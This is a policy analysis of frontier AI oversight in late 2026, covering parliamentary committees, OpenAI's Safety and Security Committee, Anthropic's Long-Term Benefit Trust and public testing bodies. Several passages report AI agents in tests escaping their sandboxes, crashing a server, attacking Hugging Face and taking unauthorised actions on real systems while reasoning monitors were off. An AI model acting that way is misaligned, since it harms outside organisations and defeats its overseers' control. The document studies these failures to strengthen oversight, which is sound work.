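On 13 October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned AI researchers, companies and officials in a single afternoon (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). In the first hour it heard from four researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. It then questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together, and in the last hour it questioned the institute's director and two senior civil servants. This order let MPs put the researchers' criticisms to the companies and then ask officials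 about the companies' answers. But the four companies shared one hour, and at least three sent policy executives rather than people who train or test models.

Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in the UK's approach. The AI Security Institute can test models only when developers cooperate. Companies have no legal duty to report incidents, and no public body can stop a release. The report also covers subjects that legislators often miss, such as companies' internal use of their models and the release of model weights, which cannot be undone. Labour, the governing party, held seven of the committee's eleven seats, so partisan opposition is unlikely to explain the report's criticisms. The MPs understood the problem well enough to say what a law should do.

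The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, had already called on 14 September for an AI law. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it asked for a single regulator with power to punish wrongdoing, advance approval of some high-risk systems, and a ban on uses incompatible with human rights. The committee was mostly concerned with people whom AI systems already affect, such as prisoners and job applicants. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its full report, objects that large developers can pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. Like the business committee, the joint committee nevertheless concluded that regulators can't test frontier models before release or prevent a release.

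By convention, the British government replies to a select committee within two months. Congress can expect less from the White House after most hearings. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations in the human rights report. The government has to answer them but can reject them. On 30 November, about two weeks after the deadline, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

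There is a case for that order. The business committee itself noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, which puts them largely beyond the reach of British law. A strict British rule might lead a company to delay a product in the UK without changing how it trains the model. But an international agreement could take years, and a company that sells in Britain could meet a duty to report incidents right away. The committee wanted domestic legislation and an international convention at the same time.

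Ministers had also heard much of this before. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that, shortly before the vote, MPs complained that the testing institute could not get access to some models and asked the next government to name the developers responsible. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but "have hesitated" over AI safety, and suggested that they feared holding back growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Access to models was still voluntary in November 2026.

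Committees in Congress and the British Parliament face different obstacles to passing laws. A committee of Congress can write a bill and send it to the full chamber, but many people must then agree to it, and any of several can delay it. A British select committee can't normally introduce a government bill, and the government controls most of the time for debate. Ministers with a majority can usually pass a law if they decide to, so more expertise in Parliament would help mainly if it persuaded them to change their priorities.

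### Publicity without a law

Some supporters of hearings think they work even when no law follows. Executives don't want to look careless in public, and lying to Congress is a crime. A hearing also creates a record that journalists, courts and regulators can use later, for example to compare what an executive said at different times. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

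Companies sometimes respond to committee scrutiny. On 16 September 2025, hours before parents told a Senate subcommittee how chatbots had harmed their children, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers. Given the timing, the hearing probably had some influence, although the company was also being sued by the parents of a boy who had killed himself. Backpage also closed its adult section more than a year before Congress changed the law.

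Publicity is less reliable when the danger is hard to see. In July 2024 five senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices, including its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI had made that promise a year earlier for a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, but had since disbanded the team. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20% on safety "across the entire company". This wording was looser than the original promise, and the senators had no way to check how OpenAI counted safety work.

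The alarm of September 2026 produced a similar result on a larger scale. Senators made speeches, companies disclosed more incidents, and the White House invited the industry's leaders to lunch. They left with the Accord, in which six companies made promises under public pressure. The Accord gave Speaker Johnson a reason not to turn those promises into law, and he cited it when reporters asked about legislation.

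Disclosure is most useful when someone with legal power acts on it. Congress did not change competition law in response to the emails about Instagram, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used similar evidence when it sued Facebook in December 2020. The commission lost five years later, so even strong documents do not guarantee a result. A committee could similarly obtain a frontier AI developer's test records and pass them to the FTC or a state attorney general, who could sue if the records contradicted the company's public claims.

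## Whether a company's board committee can stop a model

A company's directors can see its test records without a subpoena and hold back a model without a new law. The Accord relies on them for its fourth layer of control. Directors at OpenAI have used this power. The chair of its safety committee testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays. There is much less evidence that a board committee can control how a company trains and tests a model, or that it could resist a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

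### What directors can order

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, like most large US companies. Under Delaware law, shareholders normally elect the directors, and the board can delegate most of its powers to a committee of its members. A committee without delegated powers can only make recommendations. The board can change a committee's duties or replace its members, so a committee rarely has more power than a majority of the directors.

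Whoever elects the directors therefore has a lot of influence over the committee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes. A director who blocked a model against his wishes could lose their seat at the next annual meeting, even if the committee was otherwise independent.

Directors also depend on managers for most of their information, since they usually work part-time and read reports that employees have prepared. Delaware's courts expect them to make a good-faith effort to have serious dangers reported to them. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, because the board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after the 737 MAX crashes and settled it in 2021 for $237.5 million.

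These cases give AI companies a good reason to set up a safety committee, but give directors less reason to stop a model. Courts look mainly at whether a board had a working reporting system, and they rarely second-guess what directors decided after reading the reports. A board could study a worrying test result, approve the release anyway and still be fairly safe from shareholder lawsuits.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer just because they distrusted him with a public forum, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that. This legal status matters less for an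 ordinary delay, because any board may postpone a product it thinks unsafe. The status permits directors to put safety first but seldom forces them to, and public benefit is much harder to measure than profit.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was a member until that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. According to The Decoder, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Senior managers were to brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model. OpenAI (2025) told governments that the committee could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved".

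The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have challenged the change, agreed not to object on certain conditions.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, not the company. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract must also give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these subjects, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not what a delay would cost shareholders.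 The chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information on AI safety as its directors.

No advisory panel on AI has comparable powers. California can also help protect the committee's authority, since the agreement lets the state take disputes over it to a court in San Francisco and requires OpenAI to notify the state before making any material change to that authority. Even critics of the restructuring valued these terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

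The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. The nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. All ten directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board, so nearly all the people who could replace him are directors of the company he is supposed to check. When the committee meets, its other three members have to set aside the financial interests they must weigh as directors of the company.

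The two states saw this problem. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, with less than two months left, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not named the second such director. In July it had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose banks are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo's company is also a major customer, and customers want new models soon as well as reliable ones.

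Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee had any staff of its own. Kolter and Nakasone, a former head of the US military's Cyber Command, know a great deal about AI and security, but they can't examine a model in their spare time. The California agreement requires the company to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. So if the committee has no staff, the nonprofit has probably not insisted on any. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told a court in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

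Not For Private Gain comes from lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, so it may put the worst interpretation on gaps in the public record. Many of those gaps exist because OpenAI has not published the relevant documents, including the contract behind the approval right. Without that contract, outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

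Anthropic gave outsiders power over its directors rather than over particular models. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules are meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose new members in consultation with Anthropic, and they recently chose Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic says the trustees also advise its leaders on critical decisions.

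The Trust's share of the board has grown. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the original plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. By October 2026, the Trust had the right to fill four of seven seats. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, the Trust keeps this majority and can remove the directors it has elected. In theory, the trustees could keep replacing directors until the board was willing to stop a model, but this would be a slow way to stop a release that was only a week away.

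Management makes most decisions about individual models at Anthropic. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee them. But both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

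A veto makes sense there because every developer in a race can argue that its rivals would create the same danger anyway. If they all accept that argument, none of them will stop. But management writes the risk report, so it has some control over whether the argument appears to carry much weight.

The trustees have not always made full use of their rights. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong in October 2026, pointed out that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. The chief executive could break a tie, so the Trust's directors could have lost a vote on stopping a model even though the Trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board.

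After the share sale, Anthropic's seven founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of all directors except those the Trust chooses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can still overrule the Trust if employees join them. In a dispute, the founders would therefore probably win with employees' support, but they couldn't overrule the trustees if employees sided with the Trust.

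The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned how much power investors had over the Trust, whose governing agreement was then secret. One commenter argued that a pause of months or years would mean leaving the race, and doubted that Google and Amazon would have invested if the trustees could impose one. The prospectus partly addresses these concerns. Anthropic has now published the agreement, and the shares held mainly by its "strategic business partners", presumably including Google and Amazon, carry almost no votes.

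Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to defend the Trust, though. Sharma notes that an outside investor, or a group of them, can sue to enforce the agreement only after holding 10% of certain voting shares for a year, and must keep them throughout the case. Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of over $2 trillion, at which a stake that size could cost more than $100 billion. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic itself can also enforce the agreement, but if the founders broke it, probably only the trustees would try.

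| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The nonprofit's board | The existing trustees, after consulting the company |
| What it can do about a model | Require safeguards or halt a release | Reject some risk reports; otherwise, replace directors |
| What it learns | Managers' briefings and what the company's board is told | Advance notice of some major board actions, and what it learns as an adviser |
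| Who could get round it | The nonprofit's board, by changing its members | The founders and employees together |
| Who outside could enforce its rights | California's attorney general | Shareholders with a 10% stake |

The company must also be able to afford a delay. Sharma suggests that before each launch the board ask the finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and executives' pay. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a delay of that length. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly".

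### Safety frameworks at twelve developers

Most other developers have told the public less about who could stop a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for vague promises such as "may consider". One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

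The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, had a median score of 20%, with Anthropic at 49%, OpenAI at 35%, Meta at 15% and Google DeepMind at 12%. Only three of the 12 companies had a board-level risk committee. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. It was often unclear who would make the final decision on pausing a model.

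A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Any developer could appoint a risk committee within weeks, so low governance scores can't be blamed on difficult science, as low scores for predicting a model's behavior might be.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure documents. A company may have a strong committee that it doesn't mention, or ignore the one it describes. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the test report that its draft framework had led people to expect. Some frameworks are also out of date. OpenAI did not revise its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, between April 2025 and September 2026, so it did not reflect the committee's new position in the nonprofit. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that the researchers had scored. The study is good evidence that few developers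 had publicly committed to board oversight, but weaker evidence of what their boards do.

### Google's ethics council

Google once sought advice from outside its board. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss ethical questions in areas such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

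The council could not have stopped a product even if it had lasted. Its short life shows how easily a company can dissolve a body that exists only because the company wants it. It also shows that employees have power over such bodies, though in this case they used it to oppose a member rather than a product.

An outside ethics board can have some effect by resigning. In 2022, most of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, voted against even a limited police trial of armed drones. Weeks later, Axon announced that it would develop armed drones for schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days. But members can resign only once, and resigning works only if the public cares about the product and the members are free to explain why they left.

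### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more legal power than Google's council. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously disputed their right to dismiss him. The nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors did not answer to investors.

The directors held out for less than five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion and that might have collapsed without Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. Altman returned, and the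 only director who kept his seat was D'Angelo, who is now on the Safety and Security Committee.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about the safety of the company's products or the pace of its work. The dismissal should therefore not be treated as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors who can't trust what they hear about safety have a reason to dismiss the chief executive even if no particular model worries them.

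Toner also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on some users in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this in 2024 and then confirmed it. These failures bear more directly than the dismissal on whether a committee can stop a model, because a committee can't object to a release it hasn't heard about.

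The directors made their own position worse in the crisis, so it may not prove that no board can overrule a popular chief executive, as some people conclude. They gave employees and investors almost no evidence, so staff had little reason to take their side. The board had not prepared for Microsoft's offer either. A board that published a frightening test result might have kept much more support. Delaying one model is also a much smaller step than dismissing the person who runs the company. Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when his committee used its authority.

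The two powers are connected, however, because if managers ignored an order to delay a model, the directors' last resort inside the company would be to dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within days. The committee's main advantage over the 2023 board is that it could now ask California for help. Nobody has tested whether a state would go to court quickly enough to matter.

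### What the committees knew in 2026

The 2026 break-ins were a harder test because they happened while OpenAI was training and testing models. OpenAI's staff made several decisions that a safety committee might have wanted to review. On 27 June, people responding to suspicious activity linked it to a security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and restarted the tests three days later. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on those tests. OpenAI did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

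Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee took part in any of these decisions, or whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. This is a proper job for the committee, but it starts only after the harm is done. The role is also awkward if the investigation has to consider whether the committee itself should have known.

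The New York Times's report of internal warnings that executives had "brushed aside", in Basu's words, raises the same question. If those warnings reached the committee, it had the authority to act on them and apparently did not use it in time. If they didn't, its right to information was of little use, because that right covers what the company's board is told, and executives who dismiss a warning are unlikely to pass it on. Letting employees write directly to Kolter would avoid this problem. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, which includes regular reports to the directors, could do the same if employees trust the company to run it.

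OpenAI responded by publishing a technical report and letting two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident. In August it also paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it had tightened security. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI presented these as the company's decisions, and it isn't clear what the committee contributed to them. By November OpenAI was selling Astra, so the committee had presumably allowed its release.

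The committee had few written standards for judging Astra. OpenAI had concluded that the model might have "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, but the framework did not yet specify what safeguards such a model needed. In May OpenAI had published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU law. Not For Private Gain objects that it mostly covers models released to customers, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models the company uses internally. The committee can go beyond either document, but it would have to argue for each safeguard while the company was waiting to launch, because no standard had been agreed in advance.

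Even less is known about the other companies' directors. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, apparently because a contractor set up the tests wrongly. It is unclear when Anthropic's trustees or its board's safety and risk committee learned of the company's incidents, or whether they asked for the search of old records that uncovered them. The official investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually make the meeting minutes public.

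The California agreement does cover more than releases. It gives OpenAI's committee oversight of "model development and deployment", which ought to include training and tests. But a company runs tests every day and directors meet only occasionally, so they can't approve every test. Stix and colleagues propose that, for models in internal use, a board supervise the important decisions and a separate team monitor the models and enforce the rules. The directors could then decide in advance what must halt a test, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. Under such a rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would have had to stop the test without waiting for a meeting or judging whether stopping was worthwhile.

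### Why successful delays are hard to see

In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential, according to Fortune (2025). Six months later he had to answer under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which was about a different issue. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said, adding that the committee's requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions.

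Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that a board committee can delay a frontier model. It would be stronger if he had named the models or explained how long they waited and what changed. Without those details, it is unclear whether the committee did something important, such as holding up a dangerous model for two months until engineers fixed it, or only asked for an extra week to finish reading.

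The number of delays is a poor measure of a committee's influence. Companies have reason to keep a delay quiet, because rivals and investors would like to know that a model is in trouble. If a company never announced a release date, outsiders won't notice that it missed one. A good committee may also cause no delays, because engineers who expect hard questions fix the problem before the meeting.

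Even when a company announces a delay, outsiders may not know who asked for it. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. The model was released in early August. OpenAI halted the rollout of another model the day before the Accord. Either decision could have come from the committee, from managers or from engineers who found a fault. Altman has said OpenAI will put off selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects shareholders to make delays harder.

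OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing anything useful to competitors. It has promised California an annual public report on progress towards its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked it to include when and how the committee had delayed a model or demanded safeguards, how the committee learned of the summer's incidents, and what staff it has. Sharma proposes that companies record who overrides a pause, and why, before the release goes ahead. Rivals would gain little from reading that record a few months after the release, but a regulator could learn from it whether the directors had ever said no.

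## Whether public testers and scientific panels have access, staff and independence

Few directors, legislators or regulators can examine a frontier model themselves, so they depend on people who can. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said civil servants should do some of this work because developers test their own models without a common standard, and because some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments have.

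In late 2026, Britain had a well-funded testing institute with no legal right to see a developer's models. The European Union had that right but had only begun to use it. The American testing centre had little money and no such right.

### How a public test works

Testing usually starts with an agreement between the tester and the company. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US centre access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, but CIO Dive reported that the government later took down the announcement.

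The developer then lets the testers use the model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced to show what it could do for someone who got round them. The US centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons under its agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Testers might ask a model to break into a practice network or plan a laboratory procedure, and then score how far it gets. In separate tests they attack the safeguards themselves. They tell the developer what they found, suggest fixes and brief their own government, and they may also publish a report.

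An American or British institute can't require any of this. A developer can withhold a model or hand it over so late that the testers only have time to try the obvious attacks. It can also withhold its training records, or a model that its staff have been using for months. If the results are bad, the institute can't order the developer to delay release.

Testers don't need permission to examine a model whose weights anyone can download, but they get access no earlier than the public does. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China.

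Testing can itself be dangerous, and a public tester can evidently make the same kind of mistake as the companies it examines. The UK institute ran 122 tests between 25 and 28 July, using agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions, and some agents reached real systems outside the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute found no resulting harm.

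### CAISSI in November 2026

CAISSI now stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press investigation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

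CAISI has lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Khanna writes that many people attribute his removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has since been acting director.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the centre had orders to stop publishing its test results. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Budd asked the White House to let it publish again where possible, arguing that public results help American researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The centre's assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July, but by August Khanna was asking why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models,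 which Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study. If the administration only wanted to protect American developers, it would have had little reason to withhold those findings. Concern about secrecy, or disorganisation, may explain more of the silence.

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would start to answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

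Critics of moving the centre closer to the president told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where officials make decisions on AI. This argument has some merit, because Commerce imposed its June export order on Anthropic without a review by other agencies. Officials might have asked a tester whom the president's advisers knew and consulted to check the evidence.

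But the two men have other jobs that could make some findings unwelcome. Cairncross helps run the working group on the Accord, and Kratsios co-chairs PCAST, whose members include the heads of Meta and Nvidia. If CAISSI found that a signatory's controls had failed, it would be telling an official responsible for the Accord that it was not working. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a result, but outsiders could hardly detect a change in a report they never see. A bigger budget would support the hopeful view, though less strongly than a published test that embarrassed an American developer.

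### Executive Order 14409

The administration has given the main role in testing to intelligence and security officials. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things.

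One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets that threshold after consulting officials including Cairncross and Kratsios. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted through its standards institute.

The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners would get the model before the public so that they could, for example, strengthen a power grid's defences. Officials might therefore see the model well before its public release.

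The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. If the NSA thought a model too dangerous to release, it would have to persuade the developer to withhold it or find an official with separate legal power to block it. The process also leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, unless the danger involves cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing budgets and could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly or the review is too short. Gathering sensitive details about models in government systems could also attract spies.

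Outsiders can't tell how well the process works because the government has not published the framework. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This suggests that the agency did not yet have access to all of them.

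Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry American officials. There seems to be less reason to hide which companies take part or how long reviews last.

The NSA also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cybersecurity experts, and they don't depend on developers for money. But the government pays for their work, so they would be a better safeguard against company influence than against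 pressure from the White House.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more resources than CAISI. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Besides testing models, it studies how to control AI agents, gives grants to outside researchers and publishes its testing software for others to use. It had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

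Several of the institute's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how developers train and test models, but they may also share some of their former employers' assumptions. The institute's need to stay on good terms with developers is probably a greater threat to its independence, because a company that disliked a report could be slower to share its next model.

The institute is part of a government department, and no statute gives it a right of access. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary on which models the institute was testing, according to Parallel Parliament. A company that refuses access can therefore avoid the bad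 publicity that might have persuaded it to agree.

Even with good access, the institute cannot veto a model's release. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic released the models anyway and that the institute needed a legal power to delay such models. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both before launch.

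This may be the clearest case of a public tester finding a serious fault in time. It doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored the warning, because it could have fixed the worst faults before launch, and no safeguard stops every attack. But a similar warning reportedly led to the US Commerce Department's June export order on the same two models. It is not publicly known whether the institute's results had reached Commerce. If they had, American officials could have acted on them before customers had the models.

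The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants to close this gap with a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for a release and step in when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legally requiring tests before release, eWeek reported.

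Parliament has had some trouble reaching the institute too. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet its staff and got no definite answer for almost two months. On 7 September the committee wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to ask for an urgent meeting, and he testified in October. The institute mainly informs ministers, so legislators who want its knowledge have to ask for it.

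### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Commission already has the power to demand access to a general-purpose model and to restrict it. The Scientific Panel helps the Commission's AI Office decide when to use those powers.

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, after inviting applications the previous summer. The panel has 60 members, the maximum that *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows. The Commission looks for expertise and independence, and takes one to three people from each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

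Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. These rules apply only during a member's term, so former employees of developers can join. The Commission lists Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton as members, and both used to work at OpenAI. Most members work in universities.

The panel's strongest tool is a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Members can start preparing one on their own initiative. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act (European Commission), the panel must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu,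 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

The panel may need a developer's documents to make its case. To request them, the rapporteur, who leads the work, must first get the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the company. Only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help may read them, so the rest of the panel must vote partly on their account.

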